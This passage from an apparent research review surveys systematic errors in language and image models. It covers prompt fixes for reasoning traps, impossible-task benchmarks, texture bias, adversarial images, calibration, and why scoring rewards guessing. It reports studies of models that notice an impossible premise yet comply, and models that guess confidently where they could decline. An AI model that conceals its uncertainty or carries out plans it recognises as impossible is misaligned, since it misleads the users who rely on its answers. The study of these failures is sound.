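Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no such mistakes, so models could avoid the error by the middle of 2026. The car wash question had been famous for months by then, and models may have learned its answer. Memorising "drive" would help only with the active version, which is another reason to test both versions.

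### Why most prompt fixes vanished

The obvious remedy is to tell the model to think about what the task requires. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) tested several versions of this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, running each prompt 20 times with the car wash 100 metres away. The model never recommended driving when given only the question. Adding a user profile, which included that the car was parked in the driveway at home, raised the success rate to 30 percent. Making the model write down the situation, task, action and result in that order raised it to 85 percent. The model's statement of the task was about the car in all 17 successful runs and about the person in the three failures.

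The improvement was fragile. In a follow-up paper, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) found that the same ten-line prompt worked 100 times out of 100 on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. But when Jo placed the four steps inside the 60-line prompt of a commercial interview-coaching product, the success rate was 0 percent with one user profile and 30 percent with another. The long prompt told the model to "lead with specifics" and keep most answers to 30 to 60 words.

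Jo's explanation is that the model committed to an answer before reasoning. One reply from a separate trial fits this well. It opened with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the four steps, and ended with advice to drive. But the long prompt differed from the short one in many ways, including an instruction to pose as a job candidate, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

Both of Jo's studies used only the version of the question in which driving is right, so a prompt that made the model always say "drive" would have scored 100 percent. The detail about the task statements suggests that the model was not just defaulting to "drive", but only testing the gift-card version could confirm this.

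Li and colleagues ran that kind of check on their 100 pairs. They gave four models three different instructions: to think step by step, to list the conditions the goal requires, or to break the goal into steps. A useful instruction has to raise selectivity:

change in S = change in pA − change in pR

Only one of the 12 combinations of model and instruction produced an improvement that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In that combination, instructing DeepSeek R1 to break the goal into steps raised its selectivity by 0.04. Six of the changes were negative.

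GPT-5.4's results show how a one-sided test can miss a failed fix. Listing the required conditions made the model more cautious where caution was unnecessary, raising its pR by 0.049. It raised pA, which measures performance where caution mattered, by only 0.004, although the model still had many car-wash errors to correct. A fourth instruction told models to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable. This made DeepSeek R1 choose the cautious action in the removed version 31 percentage points more often, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. Its score on the active version barely changed.

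The same list of conditions had appeared to help on an earlier 500-question test by Li and colleagues, which counted a question as solved if all ten samples were right. GPT-5.4's score rose from 65.8 to 74.8 percent, and Llama 4 Scout's rose from 51.2 to 57.8 percent. But Llama's whole gain came from questions without a hidden requirement. On questions with one, which the list was meant to help with, its score fell from 66.9 to 57.0 percent.

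But one-sided scoring can't explain GPT-5.4's result, because the model improved on both kinds of question in the earlier test. The two tests also differ in how closely the versions match, in answer format and in grading, and nobody has worked out which difference made the gain disappear.

Grading is a plausible cause, because the earlier test used a language model as grader and told it the hidden requirement. When Li and colleagues checked this practice on the matched pairs, a grader that had seen the active version's requirement marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the removed version as wrong. Like an overcautious model, it enforced a requirement that no longer applied. When it wasn't told the requirement, the grader agreed with the models' actual choices on all 480 answers in the check.

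Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) report in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* that instructing models to reason greatly reduces their accuracy. Telling Claude Opus 4.6 to think step by step lowered its accuracy on the removed versions by about 40 points. The data came from May 2026, before the final pairs existed, and a single language model graded all the answers. On the final pairs, where software read the model's choice directly, the same instruction lowered Opus's accuracy by about 1 point. The large drop therefore probably came from the earlier questions or their grading.

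### Impossible tasks with plenty of numbers

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, went beyond two-option questions and asked models to plan tasks that can't be done. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 questions, each with an impossible premise and about six numbers that could prompt a model to calculate. In one, a shopper plans to pay for 280 yuan of supermarket goods with 28 amusement-park tokens, each with a face value of 10 yuan, and asks for the final price after a discount and the change due. The supermarket won't take the tokens. Other questions involve carrying sand in an open funnel, or starting to study the day after tomorrow to improve the result of an exam already taken.

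A model avoids the trap if it points out the problem and doesn't produce the plan or calculation. Of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 54.8 percent, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5 percent. Eight models scored below 30 percent, and the lowest scored 8.8 percent. Scores were lower on questions with more numbers, which fits the idea that the numbers distract the models, although those questions may also have been harder in other ways.

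These percentages don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues selected questions that made models fail. They tested each draft question on one of four strong models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-R1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro). If the trap misled the model and the question sounded natural, the draft could go into the final set. If the model avoided the trap, another model rewrote the question to hide the trap better. All four test models were also among the 12 that Wu and colleagues later ranked. The selection probably lowered their scores more than the others', so the ranking is uncertain too.

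SaliTrap also has no feasible versions of its tasks, so a model that objected to everything would score 100 percent. This makes its prompt fixes hard to judge. Telling GLM-5.1 to check first whether the task was physically possible raised its score from 25.9 to 57.4 percent. That may be a real improvement, or the model may have started objecting to ordinary requests too. Given the results on the 100 matched pairs, the second possibility needs to be ruled out.

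The most striking claim is that models often notice the trap and comply anyway. Wu and colleagues put the rate at 86.2 percent for GLM-5.1 and 81.8 percent for Kimi-K2. But their formula leaves out every response in which the model noticed the problem and refused:

published rate = noticed and complied ÷ (noticed and complied + noticed only after starting the calculation)

GLM-5.1 noticed and complied on 44.0 percent of all questions, and noticed and refused on 27.1 percent. Compliance therefore made up about 62 percent of those two outcomes combined (44.0 ÷ 71.1). The same calculation gives 64 percent for Kimi-K2 and 20 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, whose published rate is 53.1 percent.

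Even 62 percent is a lot, but some of these responses may be sensible. For example, a reply that warned the shopper about the tokens but still did the arithmetic would count as a failure, even though the shopper would have learned what mattered.

### Whether the models already know

Wu and colleagues conclude that models have the relevant common sense but that the framing of the task suppresses it. To test this, they returned to cases in which four models had noticed the trap but still complied, and asked about the impossible premise by itself. The models rejected it 90 to 97 percent of the time.

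This result is close to guaranteed, because the models had already pointed out the problem. The researchers didn't ask about the informative cases, in which a model never mentioned the problem. These made up 59.7 percent of DeepSeek-R1's responses. A model that called every statement infeasible would also have passed the test.

The car wash experiments provide better evidence. Jo's four-step prompt contained no information about cars or car washes, yet it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 0 to 85 percent, so the model must already have had the fact it needed. When it failed on the bare question, Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner was walking, and the model corrected itself 95 percent of the time, though that question strongly hints at the answer. A few failed replies mentioned that the car had to be there but still recommended walking. Claude Opus 4.5 made a similar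 mistake in Wunderlich's test, suggesting walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it.

Li, Krishnan and Padman trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether a prompt was the active or the removed version. It was right 94.5 percent of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88 percent for GPT-OSS-20B. They take this to mean that both models represent the requirement internally. But the two versions also differ in wording, probably by much more than a word or two in these early pairs, so the classifier may have detected the rewriting rather than the requirement.

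They then ran each model on a prompt that stated the requirement, copied part of the resulting internal activity, and inserted it while the model processed the original question. In Qwen3-14B, this shifted the score towards the right answer by 6.4 on the same logarithmic scale as the distance experiment, and hardly changed the answers to the removed versions. In GPT-OSS-20B, it had almost no effect. The Qwen result shows that the model can use the requirement once it has the information. It doesn't show that the model had inferred the requirement on its own from the original question, because the inserted activity came from a prompt that stated the requirement, and may even have carried the finished answer.

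It is safe to say that the models in these tests have learned that a car must be at the car wash to be washed. It is much less certain that a model that answers "walk" retrieved this fact and then overrode it. The model may never have retrieved it, and the same could be true of the people who chose "walk" in the survey.

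## Systematic errors of image models

Images allow the most direct comparison of human and machine errors, because people and networks can name the objects in the same thousands of images. Researchers can also limit how long people see each image, which makes the human answers fast too.

### Shortcuts and texture

Many errors of image models come from shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that predicts the label in its training data but is not what the label means. If nearly every boat in the training photographs is on water, a network can score well by detecting water and may then fail to recognise a boat on a trailer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of shortcut learning. It points to related problems in comparative psychology and education, and suggests that animals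 and people may take shortcuts too.

The best-known example is that image models often rely on texture where people rely on shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. ResNet-50, a standard image network of the time, classified the original photograph as a tabby cat but gave the hybrid a 64 percent probability of being an Indian elephant. Across 1,280 such pictures, counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people named the shape 96 percent of the time and ResNet-50 did so 22 percent of the time.

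Texture is a good shortcut because it is nearly enough to classify ordinary photographs. A network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an object's outline, still had the right label among its top five guesses for 70 percent of photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. The researchers then repainted the whole collection in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. Even after training on the repainted images, the patch network was right on only 10 percent of them by the same measure. A ResNet-50 trained on them classified images by shape rather than texture 81 percent of the time, so the original preference for texture came largely from the training data and not from the network's design.

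Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the hybrid pictures had texture across the background as well as on the object, which favoured texture in the networks' answers. People answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have biased them towards shape.

The researchers' own test removed one kind of information at a time. Cutting each picture into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffling the squares breaks up shapes but leaves texture intact. ResNet-50 kept 28 percent of its normal accuracy on the shuffled pictures, while people kept 76 percent. A network that relied only on texture would have kept much more of its accuracy. Smoothing the texture reduced ResNet-50's accuracy by only a fifth, but this is weaker evidence because, by the researchers' measurements, a nearly identical filter left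 about half the texture in place.

The two experiments are compatible because the hybrids show which cue the network follows when shape and texture disagree, while the shuffled pictures show which cue it needs. The 2018 result is still good evidence that networks have a preference humans don't share, but it is an overstatement to say that they use only texture.

### Whether people and networks fail on the same images

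In the 2020 study that introduced error consistency (kappa), Geirhos and colleagues found that people and networks failed on the same shape-and-texture hybrids hardly more often than expected by chance. Kappa was 0.07 between ResNet-50 and people, compared with 0.33 between one person and another. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain's visual system, also had a kappa of 0.07 with people, but 0.71 with ResNet-50. The networks' errors were therefore highly systematic but not human-like.

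Some of the gap arises because unequal accuracies mathematically limit how high kappa can be, and Klein and colleagues show that accuracies usually differ more between a person and a network than between two people.

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger comparison in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, testing 90 people and 52 networks on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and pictures with added noise. The best networks matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the sets, but still tended to fail on different images than people did.

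On five of the 17 image sets (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, hybrids and blurred pictures), more accurate networks made more humanlike errors, and networks trained on more data were both more accurate and more humanlike in their errors. On the other 12, more accurate networks did not make more humanlike errors. The amount of training data did not by itself determine how humanlike the errors were. Noisy Student, trained on 300 million images, was far more accurate than people but made quite different errors. CLIP, trained on 400 million images paired with text, made errors much more like people's.

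Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed these human data by how hard each alteration was for people. Models trained on images and text were the most consistently human-like. Older convolutional networks, such as ResNet-50, resembled people fairly well on mildly altered pictures, but their agreement with people fell almost to zero on some badly degraded ones. People who made a mistake on mildly altered pictures often chose the same wrong label, and several models came close to sharing those mistakes. However, no model agreed with people about which images they got wrong nearly as much as people agreed with each other.

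### How much comes from viewing conditions

The participants in these experiments saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise. This stopped them from taking a second look, which makes the comparison with a single pass through a network fairer. But it also meant they saw less fine detail than the networks received.

Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, tested how much this matters by blurring pictures before giving them to the networks. Blurring raised the error consistency between people and OpenCLIP, an openly available version of CLIP, from 0.28 to 0.37, close to the 0.43 between people. A filter based on measurements of human sensitivity to detail at that viewing time worked almost as well as the best blur, which supports the explanation.

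Blurring also lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy from 78 to 72 percent, the human level, and matching accuracies make a high kappa easier to reach. Some of the gain in kappa may therefore come from the network's lower accuracy. Even so, a good part of the apparent difference between human and machine vision seems to come from the visual information available to each.

The study also revises an earlier explanation of why Imagen, a model built to generate pictures, makes human-like errors. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) found that Imagen's errors were the most human-like of any model then tested. One proposed reason was that learning to generate images makes a model's vision more human-like. But Imagen also shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, and doing the same to OpenCLIP's input raised OpenCLIP's score to 0.35, above Imagen's 0.31.

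### Whether larger models are closer to people

Larger models have moved closer to people in accuracy and in their preference for shape, but not consistently in which images they get wrong. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) reported that the ViT-22B network had the most human-like balance of shape and texture at the time. According to figures from Wolff and colleagues, ViT-22B chose shape 87 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the smaller OpenCLIP, but its errors agreed slightly less with people's than OpenCLIP's did.

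The most recent results, in *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026), cover 45 models and 80 silhouettes. Thirty-four models beat the human accuracy of 72 percent, but only four of them matched the agreement between people: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5. Newer versions were not reliably more human-like. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5 were about as human-like as ResNet-50, a 2015 model.

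| Images | Solver | Error consistency with people | Between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 sets of altered images | ViT-22B | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| 17 sets of altered images | OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| 17 sets of altered images | Imagen | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| 17 sets of altered images | OpenCLIP, blurred input | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| 80 silhouettes | ResNet-50 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| 80 silhouettes | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
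| 80 silhouettes | GPT-5.5 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 80 silhouettes | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.59 | 0.49 |

Scores are comparable only within one set of images. Silhouettes were among the five sets on which networks were already becoming more human-like in 2021, so the four successes may not extend to noisy or distorted pictures. Eighty images is also very few. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per solver, because the uncertainty around a kappa value still spans about 0.2 after 400 trials.

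A human-like score on one task also does not carry over to another. Athreya and Malladi also asked models which of three photographed objects was the odd one out. Claude Opus 4.6, the most human-like model on silhouettes, agreed with the usual human choice 40 percent of the time, while always picking the object in the same position would have scored 39 percent.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents some evidence that as networks became more accurate on ImageNet, the parts of a picture they relied on matched less well with the parts people use. It also reports that extra training on human data could remove this trade-off.

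### Adversarial examples

The errors that seem least human come from adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model give a confident wrong answer. An attacker with access to a network can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the score of a wrong label, then change many pixels slightly in the direction that raises it. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reproduces a famous example in which a network classified a panda photograph correctly, but labelled it "gibbon" with high confidence after such a change. *Can you hear me now?* (2020) describes a second type, in which a network confidently recognises an object, such as a dog, in what looks to people like static.

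People are not completely immune to adversarial pictures, however. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed and colleagues (2018) showed people such pictures very briefly, and most participants became less accurate. When the correct category was not among the options, the changes to the pictures also pushed participants' choices towards the category the attack targeted.

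Any added noise might make a picture harder to recognise, so as a control the researchers flipped the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the picture. This kept the amount and kind of noise the same but stopped the pattern lining up with the object. From the comparison, they concluded that the specific pattern affected people's recognition, not just the loss of clarity.

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) shows that image models' errors make some sense to people. In one of its experiments, 87 percent of participants identified the machine's wrong label more often than chance. The paper is also sometimes cited as evidence that people share these errors, but a person can recognise why a machine might label an image "gibbon" without seeing a gibbon.

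Stronger evidence comes from networks trained to resist attacks. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) confirms that small image changes designed to fool ordinary networks barely affect people, but it also found that small changes designed with the resistant networks greatly disrupted what people saw. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) likewise found that images that fool the best resistant networks often fool people. In some of those cases, the attack may have changed the image so much that the original label no longer fits, in which case the network has hardly made an error.

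Training a network to resist attacks doesn't make it human-like in general. In the 2021 comparison by Geirhos and colleagues, networks trained this way relied more on shape, as people do, but rotating an image by 90 degrees halved their accuracy.

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, doubt that true adversarial examples exist for people, a view they call the crocodile conjecture. Disproving it would require showing that a tiny change to any picture, such as one of bananas, can make a person see any category an attacker chooses, such as a crocodile. None of the experiments above comes close to showing this. They show that brief viewing makes human errors somewhat more like those of networks, so viewing conditions explain part of the difference, but people remain much less vulnerable than networks.

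### Seeing what is usually there

Models that read both images and text can also err by answering from what they learned about similar scenes instead of what the picture shows. This resembles the errors on altered riddles, where a model gives the usual answer because the question looks familiar.

*The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) tested image models with pictures that look like famous visual illusions but contain none. In one illusion, two equal circles appear to differ in size because of what surrounds them, but in Ullman's version they really do differ. Other pictures show lines that really are crooked, or an ordinary duck in place of the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit. Many of the models treated these pictures as illusions. A model that calls the unequal circles equal, for example, gives the answer that is correct only for the original illusion.

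In an ordinary illusion test, a model may output that the circles only appear to differ because it compared them, or just because it recognised the picture. Researchers can use Ullman's versions to distinguish these explanations, much as they use matched pairs for text.

Counting gives a cleaner measure because the answer is a number. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested five models on pictures of three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. On average, the models counted the legs correctly only 2 percent of the time, and 94 percent of their wrong answers were the animal's usual number of legs. Poor counting alone would have produced errors in both directions. The models did slightly worse on birds, perhaps because their thin legs are harder to detect. They also did poorly on altered versions of other familiar things, including car logos and flags.

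A person who glanced at a five-legged dog might well miss the extra leg too. But someone asked to count the legs would normally look at each one, and the models appear to skip that step.

Later tests compare models' answers on original and altered pictures. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 answered 78 percent of questions correctly on the originals and 47 percent on the altered versions. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 71 to 47 percent. Nearly all the models tested were much more likely to give the answer that fitted their prior knowledge than to refuse or answer ambiguously. Counting was the worst category. Showing both pictures together helped many of the models, but only partly.

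The error persists in current models. *SABRE* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 60 percent on VLMBias, the full benchmark from the 2025 counting study, but 22 percent on a new, automatically generated test of the same weakness. The new test was built to expose blind spots, so the 22 percent score is a poor guide to everyday performance, but it suggests that a better score on a known benchmark may not carry over to new pictures. Another 2026 benchmark, *CounterCount*, tests fast answering directly by running 16 models with reasoning switched off by default and scoring answers that give the usual count separately from other wrong numbers.

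Image models still fail in these ways even though they have become much better at describing ordinary images. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) found that recent models described scenes about as well as people, while earlier models did worse than even the lowest-ranked human descriptions on the harder of two image sets. Ordinary scenes usually contain what a model would predict from common patterns, so a high score on them cannot show how much the model relied on the details of the image.

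## Confidence in wrong answers

Wrong answers do less harm when they come with low confidence, because a person or a program can then disregard them. That only works if a model's confidence falls when it is likely to be wrong. The usual test measures calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct.

### Calibration

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90 percent confidence, and 70 of them are correct. A calibrated model would get about 90 right, so this one is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

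Averages over all of a model's answers can hide such gaps. If the same model gives another 100 answers at 60 percent confidence and gets 80 of them right, its average confidence is 75 percent and so is its accuracy. Researchers therefore sort answers into groups by confidence, measure the gap in each group and average the gaps:

calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

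Here that gives 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20, although the overall averages match perfectly.

Confidence can be well calibrated without being informative. A model that gave every answer 75 percent confidence and got 75 percent of them right would have a calibration error of zero, but nobody could use its confidence to tell which answers were wrong.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

Researchers can read a language model's confidence from the probabilities it gives to possible answers, or ask the model to state its confidence. The two measures can differ. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked the model Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. The probabilities of "yes" should add up to 1. They added up to about 0.74 on average when read from the first token of each answer, and to about 1.05 when the model wrote them out as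 numbers.

The written figures were also crude. 0.95 and 0.05 made up 70 percent of 960 such answers. Roitman says the confidence that language models state in words is notoriously poorly calibrated.

Training affects the probabilities too. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated after it had learned to predict text, but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers. The loss may be partly superficial. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) cites an earlier finding that models trained on human preferences stopped looking miscalibrated once researchers adjusted a single number that spreads out or sharpens all the probabilities.

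Decision models return a field named "confidence", which is easy to misread. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested seven decision models with downloadable weights and found that the software running them computes this field from the highest probability alone. For a question with *n* options:

confidence = (*n* × highest probability − 1) ÷ (*n* − 1)

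Confidence is 0 when the probability is split evenly among the options and 1 when one option is certain. Three options with probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043 give a confidence of 0.844. An earlier version of the software used another formula and would have returned 0.632 for the same probabilities, but neither figure is the chance that the answer is right.

The confidence field can be misleading when a developer combines options afterwards. If three options have probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, and the last two lead to the same action, that action has a probability of 0.60, but the confidence field still shows 0.10.

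### Overconfidence in people and in language models

Psychologists often measure human overconfidence by asking people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, then asking how likely their chosen answer is to be right. On many such tests, average confidence exceeds accuracy. The gap tends to be wide on hard questions and small on easy ones, where people are often slightly underconfident. Psychologists have studied this pattern, called the hard-easy effect, since the 1970s.

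Part of the effect may be arithmetic. Someone who can't tell hard questions from easy ones might state 75 percent confidence in every answer. If they get 60 percent of the hard questions and 90 percent of the easy ones right, they will look 15 points overconfident on the hard set and 15 points underconfident on the easy set. Lure questions look like a worse case, since the people who answered 10 cents to Frederick's bat-and-ball problem thought it was easier than the people who solved it did.

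In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) examined whether language models hedge without being prompted to. They gave 142 factual questions to five models with downloadable weights, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Each question also had a version without its subject, so "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two raters marked whether each answer contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might".

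Across both versions, 75.3 percent of wrong answers contained no hedge. This figure includes answers with mild qualifiers such as "likely", which the raters did not count as hedges. Hedged answers were wrong 64 percent of the time and unhedged ones 40 percent, but wording was only a weak guide to which answers were wrong. Given one wrong and one right answer picked at random, someone who guessed that the less certain one was wrong would be correct 56 percent of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50 percent by chance.

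When the subject was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time and otherwise guessed. Their error rate on the questions they answered rose from 39 to 52 percent. According to the published figures, the share of answers with a hedge also rose, from about 14 to 22 percent, but most of the extra errors still came without a warning. This loosely resembles the hard-easy effect, because confidence responded too little to difficulty. Since hedges don't express confidence as a percentage, the study can't show whether these models were more or less overconfident than people.

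### Why tests may reward guessing

On three attempts, the model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, all wrong, although the prompt asked for an answer only if the model knew it. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that such guesses persist because of how developers score their models. Their argument has five steps:

1. A model that learns to imitate text will make errors about facts that follow no pattern, even if the text contains no errors. Spelling has patterns that a model can learn, but nothing about a person's name reveals their birthday. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in the training data. If 20 percent of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20 percent wrong.
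2. Later training could replace these errors with "I don't know". As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary, points out, a model that can decline to answer is not bound to make things up.
3. Most influential tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of the ten that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for declining, and the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit at most.
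4. Under that scoring, guessing always has the higher expected score. Even a random birthday is right one time in 365, and "I don't know" never earns anything.
5. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they tend to keep the ones that guess.

The proof, the review of tests and the arithmetic are solid. The last step is the least certain because it concerns what developers do, but there is good evidence that the incentive exists. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but its accuracy, the share of all questions answered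 correctly, was slightly lower.

They also tested a simple remedy on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered every question twice and declined to answer if it judged its two answers inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from 28 to 9 percent of questions. Correct answers also fell, from 71 to 61 percent, so a leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank the more reliable version lower. The experiment shows that such scoring discourages a useful fix, but not how much of today's overconfidence the scoring has caused.

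### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that existing tests deduct points for wrong answers and state the deduction in the question. The designer of a test chooses a threshold *t*, the confidence above which an answer should be worth giving. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs:

penalty = *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

If *p* is the model's chance of being right, the expected score for answering is:

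*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

This is positive when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. To get the best score, a model should therefore answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
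| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that the American SAT once used. Telling the model the rule is newer, and lets it guess freely when there is no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high. The four leading models did decline more often as the stated threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9 they all scored below zero, worse than a program that replied "I don't know" to every question, so by this measure all four were strongly overconfident.

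Moon raises the main empirical objection, which is that a model may decline more often without applying the threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average rate of declining from 20 to 91 percent at a threshold of 0.75. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models decline more, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points. The explicit option to abstain, rather than the threshold, had made the models decline more often.

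Moon also gave the models the probability that an answer was correct, so they only had to compare two numbers. The models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

These models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, which respond to the threshold at least somewhat. Moon reports that Kumaran and colleagues (2026) found that large models declined more questions as the threshold rose but didn't follow it accurately. GPT-4o declined 47 percent of questions when it needed to be only 10 percent sure. Models' failure to follow the rule today doesn't make it a bad way to score them, because Kalai and colleagues want it to change what developers train for. Moon's attempts at such training had limited success. One model trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose but still failed a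 test that Moon had set in advance.

Training on human preferences is another likely cause of confident errors, besides scoring. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale (2025)* points out that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Such training would reward confidence even if every test penalised guessing.

Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a threshold in ordinary questions, and that scoring only correct answers, errors and refusals leaves out useful replies such as "I would guess". A model could follow a stated threshold perfectly in a test and still need to work out how much an error would harm a particular user.

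The rule also depends on the model's estimate of its chance of being right. It discourages guesses that the model rates as doubtful, but not a lure answer that the model rates as nearly certain.

### Jev on classic and edited problems

Jev, TypeSafe's decision model, has made errors of this kind. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) collected 41,500 of Jev's responses to classic bias experiments and a pricing task between 30 September and 5 October 2026, and later another 15,000 on conjunctions.

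The study began with nine reflection problems: Frederick's three numerical problems, three verbal puzzles and a new version of each verbal puzzle. Jev answered each one 500 times and was right every time. On the bat-and-ball problem, it gave the correct answer an average probability of 96 percent. The lowest average was 91 percent, on a new puzzle about a cycling race. Jev may have learned the answers to the numerical problems in training, because the researchers did not alter them, but memorisation alone explains the results less well given that Jev also solved the new verbal puzzles.

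The conjunction task was similar to the Linda problem. Jev had to choose whether it was more probable that a person held a certain job or that they held that job and also belonged to an activist group. The job alone must be at least as probable. Jev chose correctly in all 500 runs of the original version and wrongly in all 500 runs of an edited version.

Jev's average confidence in those wrong answers was 94 percent with the options in one order and 95 percent in the other. Because the confidence field is a rescaled probability, Jev put 97 to 98 percent of its probability on the wrong option, on average. Software that passes only uncertain cases to a slower model or a person would have missed all of these errors.

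To see whether the error went beyond this question, the researchers wrote 30 more scenarios, varying the subject, wording, language, grammatical quality and plausibility of the added detail. Jev broke the conjunction rule in 54 percent of these 15,000 responses, slightly more than the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

Jev's errors depended heavily on the scenario, though. It got eleven scenarios right in every run and nine wrong in every run. It also did worse when the combined statement came first (40 percent correct) than when it came second (52 percent). In two scenarios, swapping the options changed accuracy from 0 to 100 percent. Even if the 30 scenarios were typical of such questions, the 54 percent would be uncertain by roughly 16 points either way, because there were so few scenarios and accuracy varied so much between them.

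Jev's perfect score on the original version suggests familiarity, but the researchers say it doesn't prove memorisation. Jev also scored perfectly on some scenarios it had presumably never seen. Ambiguous wording could explain some of the errors, as it can with the Linda problem.

### Choices that hold while probabilities move

Jev's choices seemed almost unaffected by two other classic biases, framing and the sunk-cost fallacy. In the framing test, Jev chose between a certain outcome and a gamble with the same expected value, described as either gains or losses. In the classic human experiment, 72 percent of people chose the certain option when the outcomes were described as gains, but only 22 percent did when they were described as losses. In the sunk-cost test, Jev decided whether to invest in an unattractive project, with or without money already spent on it. The sunk-cost fallacy is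 investing because of past spending, even though that money is gone either way.

| Test | Jev's choices | Change in average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Framing, original | Certain option: 100% under gains, 97% under losses | Gamble: up 34 points under losses |
| Framing, edited | Certain option: 100% under both | Gamble: down 11 points under losses |
| Sunk cost, original | Never invested | Investing: up about 5.5 points after earlier spending |
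| Sunk cost, edited | Never invested | Investing: up about 9 points after earlier spending |

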